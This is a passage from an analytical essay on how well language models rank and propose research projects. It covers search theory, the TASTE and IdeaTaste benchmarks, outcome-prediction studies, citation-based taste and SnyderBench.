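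An approach that takes less computation is to score the projects separately but update the scores after every result. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) studies this approach for a version of the problem in which the searcher minimises total cost. If the update uses only the fact that the search hasn't ended, the cost is at most 4.428 times that of the best policy that fixes the order of boxes in advance. If it uses the exact value found in each box, the bound is 5.828 times.

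The test of the language model is useful only because it lets the team change the order, and that benchmark leaves this benefit out. Updating the scores as results come in doesn't capture it either. At the start the fixes score 10 and the test scores −2, so the team tries a fix. If that fails, the other fix is certain to work and its score rises to 25, so the team tries it next. The expected total is 17.5, the same as without updating.

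*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) shows that repeatedly picking the option with the largest expected gain achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible expected value for a fixed number of picks, provided two conditions hold. Extra projects must never do harm, and returns must diminish, meaning that no option's expected contribution grows as results come in. The test breaks the second condition, because a fix with an expected payoff of 20 before the test may have one of 40 afterwards. The paper also shows that, without diminishing returns and under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient method can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best value, and this limit applies to agents as much as to ranking services.

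A company that shows its ranker the whole portfolio concedes part of the critics' argument. The figure of 23 applies to a plan, and the test is worth running only because of what the team will do next. So the service has to search over plans, which is what Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about. It also needs to see most of what the company is doing, which weakens Drexler's safeguard of giving different services different information. And a reviewer can no longer check a proposal's score by reading that proposal alone.

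The company doesn't have to concede that the service needs a goal of its own that lasts from one project to the next. In the models of Chawla and colleagues and of Golovin and Krause, a policy is a function that takes the results so far and returns the next thing to try. After each result, a new copy of the service could apply that function and then stop. With the complete record and enough computing time, each copy can choose as well as a system that has run since the beginning. In these models the record is just a list of boxes opened and prizes found, whereas Ngo doubted that anyone could write down everything a researcher understands about a project.

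## How well models rank proposals before anyone tries them

The index rules require a chance of success and a payoff for every project, and a ranking service has to estimate both from a few paragraphs of text. Researchers usually test this by showing a model two proposals and asking which is better. They then check its answer against the preferences of experienced researchers, experimental results, or later citations, depending on the test. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

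### What experienced researchers prefer

TASTE, the test built from pairs of AI safety proposals, uses expert preference. Baig and colleagues began with 93 projects that researchers had pitched to fellows on a four-month programme at Anthropic. A Claude model inferred what question might have motivated each project, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. A Claude-based system then wrote new proposals to address these questions. After filtering, 45 questions remained, each with three proposals.

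Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time researcher). Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then after talking in pairs.

At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a model classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

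After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers marked as strongly confident, but stayed near chance for less confident ones. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, because a few proposals dominated the resulting set. That left 92 pairs, 74 of which compare answers to different questions.

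The human score of 77% is an estimate, because often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from someone who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, and checked whether the first researcher's preferred proposal got the higher score. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs without a tie. Counting only researchers who had scored both proposals gave 83%, but on just 50 pairs. Leaving out the four most frequent proposals lowers the estimate to about 70%. These figures apply to pairs that somebody considered clear-cut, not to pairs picked at random from a company's list.

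Anthropic's Fable 5 came first among 19 models, with 60%. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 59%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both very good at long practical tasks, scored 51% and 48%. With 92 pairs, these scores are hard to tell from luck. Random guessing would give a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best of 19 random guessers would score almost 60% on average.

Fable 5's score rises when it thinks for longer, which is better evidence that it has some real ability. It got 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. When it had to rate each proposal without seeing the other, it went from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats. The newest model tested came out in July 2026, and stronger ones have followed, so 60% may no longer be the best a model can do.

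Fable 5 scored only two points lower on TASTE when it rated each proposal alone, which is the most restricted kind of ranking service. But TASTE covers only the separate merits of two proposals. It includes no proposal whose value depends entirely on other projects, as the value of the cheap test of the language model did.

Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to score worst. A company can ask in both orders and average the answers, as Baig and colleagues did, but a preference that depends so much on order is probably weak.

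The wording of the question had a larger effect. People and models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications still rested mainly on fit with that question, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Fable 5 ranked 69% of the pairs from different questions correctly, but only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. A manager who asks a ranking service for the best way to fix the contracts might therefore get the proposal that most obviously repeats the request.

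Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier judgements had mixed effects. With examples and the scoring instructions, Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models often used the examples to form crude rules about things like which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A reader of Baig and colleagues' post announcing the test objected that both the researchers and the models had too little to go on. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. A research director choosing a project for the year would take longer and look things up. The test therefore measures quick judgement, which may be enough for a service that sorts hundreds of proposals, but a company would want more from one that picks its main project for the year.

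Models did somewhat better in *Ideation Arena* (2026), which collected over 6,000 expert votes on proposals by 14 models and five agent systems. Another set of 14 models judged the proposals and matched the experts on overall quality 60% to 73% of the time, mostly in the low to mid 60s. They did worst on feasibility. Proposals from so many sources probably vary more in quality than those in TASTE, which all came from one system, and this would make them easier to tell apart. *Ideation Arena* still concludes that models are unreliable substitutes for expert judges.

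### How far early ratings mislead

Matching the experts is only useful if the proposals they prefer turn out better. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this by having 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea, so that nobody could pick the most promising one. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19, all about new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent about 100 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from, using much the same form that reviewers had earlier used for the proposals.

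| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure as proposals, but lower on all of them as finished projects. Forty-three projects are too few to establish that the AI ideas ended up worse, but their scores clearly fell more. Proposal scores also predicted the results of individual projects poorly. Most correlated only weakly with the later scores, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so the proposals that excited reviewers most tended to become the less exciting papers.

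Judging by the reviewers' comments, one reason may be that people who read a proposal often assumed the method would work. One predicted a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, reviewers asked whether the method beat simple alternatives, whether the comparison was fair and how much the method cost to run. Some AI proposals had also promised studies with native speakers or other specialists, which the researchers replaced with automatic ratings to save time and money. But Si and colleagues got the same result when they left out the six projects with this change.

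Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and prompting is a small part of AI research, so the gap could be different today. Still, the early ratings of human ideas mostly changed little, with a modest fall in the overall score. The reviewers were too optimistic mainly about proposals written by a language model. All the proposals in TASTE were written that way, and nobody has carried out the projects. A ranking service trained to reproduce the TASTE researchers' preferences might therefore learn which model-written proposals look good to an expert, and rank highest some that would later disappoint.

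### Which method scores better

Experimental results are a firmer standard because they don't depend on what reviewers find exciting. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that had been compared in the same conference paper. The right answer was the method that did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 of these pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs that each contained at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended.

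This system got 77% right, while GPT-4.1 without the extra training got about 52% with the same search tool. To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues used 45 of the harder pairs, on language processing, and recruited five specialists for each topic. The system scored 64.4%, and the specialists' majority vote scored 48.9%. Picking the best specialist for each topic after seeing the results raises the human score to 60%. These scores correspond to 29, 22 and 27 correct pairs out of 45, so luck could account for some of the system's lead.

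The specialists agreed with their own majority 75% of the time. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with theirs 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward the majority. As in TASTE, experts working alone for about ten minutes agreed little with one another.

The scoring was stricter for the models than for the people. Wen and colleagues asked a model about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted the answer as wrong unless it chose the same idea both times. A model that guessed at random would therefore score 25%, so one that scores 52% may know a fair amount. For example, if a model gives a stable answer on 70% of the pairs and gets 52% of all pairs right, it is right on 74% of the pairs with stable answers.

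A model could also score well without understanding research by picking the newer idea, because authors mostly publish papers in which their own method wins. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won, and that adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea hardly affected the system's judgments. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as always choosing the more specialised method. For 255 of the 289 shortcuts they tested, the system was at least 62% accurate on pairs where the shortcut would have given the wrong answer.

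The test closest to a company's situation used unpublished work. Wen and colleagues took 35 projects that experts had carried out in Si's research on AI-generated ideas, and had their system predict whether each new idea had beaten its baseline. Excluding ties, it was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in 12, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the ability extends beyond published papers.

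Mule and colleagues showed that a much smaller model, with eight billion parameters, can learn the same kind of task. It reached 77.1%, while GPT-5 got 61.1% without special training. They counted inconsistent answers as wrong. But their test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the model was comparing methods from the same period, not predicting future ones. On benchmarks outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, the best version of the small model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. The small model scored at most 13% there without the training, so most of what it had learned carried over to other fields, but its clear lead over GPT-5 did not. One version, trained to give reasons, began to prefer ideas because they were "more recent", even though the descriptions had no dates.

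A company that wanted such a ranker for its own research would need a record of its finished comparisons, and perhaps a new record for each new field it entered. Newer general models may reduce this need. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose almost 300 changes to machine-learning programs from eight old competitions. Before training each changed program, they asked five models to predict its new score. Without special training, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 76%. But half of the changes were deliberate attempts to make the program worse, and results would probably be harder to predict for a list of proposals that were all meant to help.

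The models were worse at predicting the size of a change. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49), though this share ranged from 39% in a competition on dog breeds to 94% in one on toxic comments. All five models underestimated large changes. When the score improved by two standard deviations, the best model predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

That error could change which project comes first. In the earlier example of Weitzman's rule, the redesign (project A) had a payoff of 100 and an index of 50, while the new training data (project B) had a payoff of 55 and an index of 45. If a service predicted both payoffs at 60% of their true size but got the costs and chances right, the indices would be 10 for A and 23 for B, and the team would start with the wrong project. The company can correct the error by scaling the predictions up if the error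 is always the same size and enough projects have finished to measure it.

### What attracts attention later

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations to measure whether a piece of research mattered to anyone afterwards, which neither expert preference nor benchmark results show. It defines a paper's potential impact as its expected number of citations over time, and asks models to pick the more-cited of two papers from the same field and period.

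They trained models on about 720,000 such pairs. Training raised the best model, which has 30 billion parameters, from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 scored nearly as high, 81.6%, without this training. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training pairs. Although it had learned only from citations, it also picked the paper with the better peer-review scores 88.5% of the time and the one with more online attention 86.3% of the time.

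These high scores come from an easier task than ranking proposals. The models read the title and abstract of a finished paper, and abstracts usually include the results. For *TastyBench*, an early test from 2025, Parv Mahajan and two collaborators took 38 papers on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning and had a model reduce each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the findings. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and the team checked the resulting ranking against how quickly each paper had gathered citations.

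Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally poorly. Longer descriptions of the methods didn't help much. When Gemini could read whole introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the actual one. This suggests that much of what predicts citations isn't in the idea. The test was also harder because all the papers were on one narrow subject and each had at least 20 citations. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about the same benchmark, asked whether a human researcher could score well on it. Until that is known, a low score isn't evidence that models have worse taste than people.

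The main objection to using citations is that they favour fashionable subjects, since the number a paper can get depends on how many people work on its subject. A small improvement to a popular training method may get hundreds, while the first workable method for detecting hidden aims may get a dozen because few people study the problem. Comparing papers within a field removes only part of this effect. Tong and colleagues also compared papers linked to the same university researcher, and papers on similar topics, and training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. So the model wasn't just recognising famous names or popular subjects. But they acknowledge that such controls can't remove every bias, and that some important papers get few citations at first.

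Tong and colleagues present the results on review scores and online attention as evidence that the model learned something general about scientific value. But reviewers, authors and people online belong to overlapping communities and tend to get excited about the same things, so a model that had learned only what is popular would also do well on all of these measures.

A company that let a service trained on citations choose its research would tend to put compute where many researchers are already working. That may be reasonable if it wants results that others can build on, but citations are a very poor guide to neglected questions, because few people have written about them.

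### Beating experts on results and trailing them on worth

Wen and colleagues' system outperformed experts, while every model in TASTE fell well short of them. Both results can be true of the same model because the tests measure different things. Suppose the team with the contract problem asks whether new training data or a new internal design will score higher on its 500 questions. Someone has already chosen the goal and the measure, and thousands of published comparisons show which kinds of method tend to score higher. A model can learn from more of these comparisons than a researcher could read in a career.

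Suppose the team is deciding whether to work on the contracts or on the model's tendency to agree with everyone. Even perfect forecasts can't settle this alone, and there is no large record of such choices for a model to learn from. Most pairs in TASTE present this kind of choice.

The two tests also used experts differently. Wen and colleagues compared experts with models and used experimental results to determine who was right. Baig and colleagues treated the experts' judgements as the correct answers, so a model with better judgement than the experts would be marked wrong wherever it disagreed with them.

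Experts' rate of agreement can be higher or lower than their accuracy. Two researchers who are each right 87% of the time and make independent mistakes will agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). If they follow the same mistaken fashion, they can agree just as often but be right much less often. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers therefore shows how differently they judge, but it is only indirect evidence that the model judges worse.

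Baig and colleagues also asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had almost no correlation with the models' own preferences.

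The models could therefore detect something that the researchers cared about, but their rankings did not reflect it. This supports keeping prediction separate from ranking. A company could ask a service to assess novelty, importance and tractability separately, and apply its own weights. Whether this would improve the ranking of new proposals is unknown, because the correlations come from 92 overlapping pairs.

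### What a given accuracy is worth

Suppose a company must choose between two projects, one worth 10 and the other worth 4, and doesn't know which is which. Tossing a coin yields 7 on average, and always choosing correctly yields 10, a gain of 3. A ranker that is right with probability *a* yields 10*a* + 4(1 − *a*) on average, which is 7.6 at 60% and 8.6 at 77%. Its share of the possible gain is 2*a* − 1, which is a fifth at 60% and just over half at 77%.

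Accuracy at picking the better of two projects counts every mistake equally, but a ranker will usually make more mistakes when the projects are close in value, where mistakes matter less. Bansal and colleagues account for this with a simple model in which the true values and the predictions both follow bell curves, with a correlation ρ between them. Choosing the project with the highest prediction then gives a fraction ρ of the gain from a perfect choice, however many projects there are. They calculate that Opus 5.5, with R² = 0.49 and so ρ = 0.7, would get about 70% of the possible gain on their experiments. Under the same assumptions, the chance of picking the better of two projects is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so an accuracy of 60% means ρ = 0.31 and 77% means ρ = 0.75.

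| Accuracy on pairs | Average value in the example | Share of possible gain, all mistakes equally costly | Share of possible gain, most mistakes on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 7.6 | 20% | 31% |
| 77% | 8.6 | 54% | 75% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 100% |

Even a weak ranker can be useful on a long list. The best of 30 projects is on average about two standard deviations better than a typical one. A ranker with 60% accuracy that chooses from 30 projects gains 0.31 × 2.04 = 0.63 standard deviations, while a perfect judge choosing from two gains only 0.56. Since a proposal service can write 30 proposals cheaply, this is a strong argument for using rankers long before they are as good as experts.

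The argument is weaker if some proposals look far better than they are, because a longer list contains more of them and they rank at the top. Si and colleagues' tests of AI ideas suggest that this happens with model-written proposals. The 60% figure is also probably too high for an ordinary list, since it comes from pairs that an expert found easy to separate.

How useful a ranker is depends on what it replaces. If an agent has 500 hour-long experiments to choose from and nobody has time to read them, a ranker that picks the better of two 60% of the time is clearly better than an arbitrary order. For a three-month project, a team of researchers would otherwise make the choice. If they pick the better project 77% of the time, handing the choice to a 60% ranker saves them perhaps a day of reading but lowers the average value from 8.6 to 7.6.

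The team could keep the choice and use the ranker as a second opinion. If the ranker's mistakes are independent of the team's, the two will agree 55% of the time, and the team will be right in 83% of those cases. When they disagree, the team will be right only 69% of the time. Disagreement is never a good enough reason to switch, because the ranker is less accurate than the team, but it does show which choices deserve more thought.

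An average can also hide a bias against one subject. Suppose 5% of the pairs in a test compare a good proposal for detecting hidden aims with a worse proposal on another subject, and a ranker gets every one of them wrong. It can still reach 77% overall if it gets 81% of the other pairs right. To find such a bias, a company would have to measure accuracy separately for each subject it cares about. In a test with 92 pairs, 5% is about five pairs. An unbiased ranker with 60% accuracy would get all five wrong about 1% of the time, but it would get at least three wrong about a third of the time, so a partial bias would be very hard to detect.

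## What models propose when they pick the question

A ranking service can only choose from the projects on its list, so if all 30 proposals are dull, even a perfect ranker will return a dull one. People already use language models to help fill such lists. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring research directions often asked it what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

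Many tests of AI research, including Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, give the model a problem to work on, so they can't measure how good the model's own suggestions are. Three tests from late 2026 let the model choose the problem.

### Matching the next year's papers

*IdeaTaste* compares models' proposals with what researchers went on to do. It covers four areas of AI research: machine-learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which are learned simulations of an environment. In each area, an agent has 20 steps to search papers released by the end of 2025 and revise a draft, and then submits one proposal. *IdeaTaste* compares each set of 300 proposals with the papers that people released between January and August 2026, which number 1,136 in the smallest area and 5,188 in the largest.

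A language model first reduces every proposal and paper to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search finds the five most similar proposals, and another model compares them with the paper part by part. If any of the five proposals shares the paper's problem, the problem counts as covered.

Rare matches count for more. If a fraction *p* of the human papers share a part with another human paper, that part has a weight of −log₂ *p*. In machine-learning systems, 28% of papers share their problem with another paper and 4% share their approach, so the problem has a weight of 1.8 and the approach 4.6. The approach and the plan together make up nearly three-quarters of the total weight in that field.

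Human papers rarely match each other either. When *IdeaTaste* compares each 2026 paper with the other 2026 papers, the score is only 11% to 14%, depending on the area. The models' proposals scored roughly 2%, about 18% of this human level. The literature they cited came closer, at 26% of the human level.

Part of the gap arises because 300 proposals have fewer chances of a match than 5,188 papers. But when some sets of proposals grew to match the number of human papers, up to 17 times their original size, their scores rose slowly and levelled off far below the human score.

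### Problems and approaches

*IdeaTaste* concludes that models are better at finding what to work on than deciding how to do it. The table shows how many of the 2026 papers had a match on each part, for the two models with published details. The figures are averages over the four areas and four ways of instructing the agents.

| 2026 papers matched by | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
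| Other 2026 papers | 24% | 36% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout | 6.4% | 12% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Both models matched people's problems far more often than their approaches, but people also matched each other's problems about five times as often as each other's approaches. Llama matched people's problems 26% as often as other people did, and their approaches 31% as often, so it had no special weakness in approaches. DeepSeek's rate relative to people fell from 8% on problems to 5% on approaches and 1% on plans, which fits the conclusion better. Both models still missed most of the problems that people chose.

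The other evidence comes from labelling each document's task and method. In automated research, people's papers covered 200 different tasks. An equally large set of DeepSeek proposals covered 192 when each agent had an assigned topic and could read proposals from an earlier round. But the agents combined tasks and methods differently, and their proposals included only about half of the combinations in the human papers, counting common ones more heavily.

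But when DeepSeek's agents chose freely, they covered only 36 tasks, and only 39 when they were shown which directions were common and how common they were. The wide coverage therefore came largely from the assigned topics, which *IdeaTaste* had drawn from the existing literature, so it is weak evidence that the models knew what to work on. A company could get a more varied list by giving its proposal service a different topic each time, and could make sure that detecting hidden aims is one of them, but people would then be making part of the choice.

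### Whether matching is a fair test

A proposal that matches no paper might be a good idea that nobody has had yet. To check, eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The proposals trailed by 4 points on presentation and by 20 on expected success.

Half of the documents had a match in the other group. The overall gap was 11 points in both halves, but on expected success, proposals trailed papers by 15 points in the matched half and 26 in the unmatched half. *IdeaTaste* takes this as a sign that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

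This comparison favors the 2026 papers. Researchers seldom publish ideas that failed, so most of the papers describe something that worked, while nobody has tried the proposals. An average untested proposal written by a person would probably also seem less likely to succeed than an average paper.

Matching people's ideas is also a poor guide to quality. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, K2 Horizon and Qwen3.8-27B matched them least and got the three highest overall ratings, while Llama 4 Scout matched them most and got by far the lowest. The ratings are rough, with 16 proposals per model, but a good measure of taste should not fall as expert ratings rise.

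One advantage of the measure is that a published paper reflects a choice somebody backed with months of work, while a reviewer risks less by giving a score. But people writing in 2026 could also respond to that year's new models and results, which were missing from the frozen literature. A service whose proposals perfectly matched published papers would also give a company the projects its rivals were about to publish.

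The other two models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and none of the six was among the strongest of late 2026. Two of the six finished training before 2026 and couldn't have seen the papers, yet they matched more ideas than the four newer ones, so leaked answers don't explain the scores. *IdeaTaste* found no benefit from newer models within this group, but that doesn't show how the leading models would do.

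### Small experiments from recent papers

Kanke used six stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026 and proposed five small experiments based on each paper. It did this once alone and once as a team of several copies of itself. For each experiment, the model named a result in advance, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points, and estimated the chance of getting it. It also ranked the five experiments.

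Of the 415 experiments the models proposed, 412 ran successfully, and three models audited those. An experiment was sound if it followed its description and validly tested its question, valuable if it scored at least 2 out of 3 for research value, and new if a literature search by two models found nothing close to it. In total, 194 of the 415 met all three conditions. About three in five of the experiments proposed by the four larger models did, compared with about one in five from the two smaller ones.

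Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper with an idea that wasn't obvious. An idea counted as not obvious if at least two of three model reviewers thought few or none of ten researchers would have listed the experiment. Two-thirds of all the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. Almost half appeared on lists of follow-ups that models had written after reading only the paper.

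GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two-thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in an unobvious way, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed closer to it. The two GPT models' predictions came true in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for the two Claude models, partly because the GPT models chose stricter tests. A manager who judged proposal services by how often their predictions came true would therefore tend to keep the more cautious ones.

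The agents' rankings were of little use. The experiment they ranked first was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. The experiment they had written down first did about as well, trailing by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15), so ranking may have a modest benefit. In almost half of the cases, the two were the same experiment. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

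The agents' forecasts were better than their rankings. Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while a forecaster who always gave the average success rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five descriptions, did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature. Averaging the forecasts of six models gave a score of 0.179.

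This supports splitting the work between a proposal service and a prediction service. Ngo had doubted that one service could pass its understanding of an idea to another, but a one-page description seems to have been enough here. Kanke warns that the study's design may partly explain this, because each description had to be complete enough for a separate system to carry out the experiment. Plans for a year's research are rarely that complete.

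For every five experiments, teams produced 0.71 more that were sound, valuable and new than single agents did, but the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 1.52. Teams also cost more, at about $24 for five experiments compared with $15 for single agents. Both prices are low enough that a company could run all five experiments without ranking them when the experiments are this small.

### What the model auditors add and hide

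Models made every judgement in Kanke's study, and two of the three auditors were also among the six models that wrote proposals. This matters a good deal for the judgements of value, because Baig and colleagues found that models often disagree with experienced researchers about value. Soundness is less of a concern, since an auditor can check it against the description, the results and the files.

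The auditors' preferences could also have distorted the result on rankings. They ranked obvious follow-ups higher, and the agents tended to write obvious experiments first, so the experiment written first may have done well because both favored the same safe ideas. People who cared more about surprising results might have ranked it lower, and the agents' considered first choice could then look either better or worse by comparison.

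The 194 is therefore the number of experiments that models rated as worthwhile. A company could check this figure with little effort by having its researchers score a random sample. If they accepted 35 out of 50, about 136 of the 194 would meet their standards. The company could also test its novelty judges separately with a benchmark such as the one described in Wiggers (2026), *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, which the research institute Ai2 released in October.

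The agents also knew that every experiment would run regardless of its rank, so the ranking had no consequences. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own proposals, and giving the same budget to people for comparison.

### Better designs for weaker questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tried something similar in political economy. They showed 19 models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who had been Hall's adviser. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach people more about something important if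 nobody yet knew the answer.

GPT-4 beat Snyder's papers only 9% of the time, because early models tended to design studies around crude comparisons, such as between states that had adopted a policy and states that hadn't. From January 2026, almost all the new models won more often than they lost. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history creates groups that are otherwise alike.

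The questions improved much less. 杨 (2026) reports in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews, that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on design, but no OpenAI model won more than half on the question. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder's papers on that measure.

That is a very high bar, because Snyder's highly cited papers are the successes of a long career, while each model was judged on all its usable attempts. Most political scientists would probably lose the same contest, but no other researchers took part, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models' questions are worse than an ordinary professional's. A company would also rank a model's proposals before using any, and the best of 15 may be much better than the average.

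Hall and Myers also found that the human graders didn't consistently agree about the quality of the questions. They wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person asked it, in which case there may be no objective standard for a model to reach. But if the graders had disagreed at random, every model would have scored near 50%. A model that stays well below that must be losing because of a preference that at least some graders share. If those are mainly the AI graders, the low scores would be better evidence about models' preferences than about political science.

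### Why the tests find different weaknesses

*IdeaTaste* finds that models are weakest at proposing approaches, while Hall and Myers find that they are weakest at proposing questions. Much of the difference comes from what the two tests measure. *IdeaTaste* gives a model credit for a problem if any 2026 paper in the area, however minor, addresses the same one. In Hall and Myers's test, SnyderBench, the question has to beat one from a famous paper. *IdeaTaste* is stricter about approaches, because it gives credit only for the one a person chose, while SnyderBench accepts any convincing design. A model that invented a better method than anyone in the field would therefore win in SnyderBench but get no credit for the method in *IdeaTaste*.

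The fields also differ. Political economists have a fairly small set of accepted ways to separate cause from effect, and an expert can often tell from a description whether one of them fits. In AI research, a method can look convincing but fail when someone runs it, as happened with many of the model-written ideas that Si and colleagues had people carry out.

The choice of models may matter as much. Hall and Myers found a large improvement in design with the leading models of 2026, and *IdeaTaste* tested none of these. Kanke's results come from leading models working on AI research. Most of those experiments were sound but few opened a new direction, which is closer to the results of SnyderBench than to those of *IdeaTaste*. So the field can't be the whole explanation, although a 45-minute experiment needs a much simpler approach than a full paper.

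Models can also find good approaches in AI research when they are allowed to test them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in language models, such as deception and excessive agreement with users. The agents could train a model for about half an hour, see how it scored on public benchmarks, and try again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents people's ideas to start from didn't help.

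The agents in *IdeaTaste* ran no experiments, so their approaches were first drafts. A company that lets agents experiment can improve a poor approach in a few hours, at least when it has a score to improve, but it has no similarly quick way to find out that it chose the wrong question.

Choosing the topic for the agents doesn't guarantee new ideas either. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes a study in which 35 laboratories set the research topics and 936 agents worked on them for twelve weeks, sharing papers and reviewing each other's work. The agents were good at catching errors, often their own, but had few new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) likewise reports that the research was rigorous but still needed human guidance.

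### Many agents, one favourite project

A proposal that is good on its own may be worth little if a hundred other agents have made it too. On one of Kanke's seven papers, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or in teams. In *IdeaTaste*, when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose its own topics, more than 80% of a typical proposal's content, weighted by rarity, also appeared in other proposals from the same population, compared with about 14% for human papers.

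This weakens the earlier argument that even a poor ranker is useful on a long list. If 30 proposals are six ideas in five versions each, the best is about 1.27 standard deviations above average instead of 2.04, and a ranker with 60% accuracy gains 0.39 instead of 0.63. Variety may also help agents once they start work. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, found that agents with more varied ideas tended to do better on a set of machine-learning competitions.

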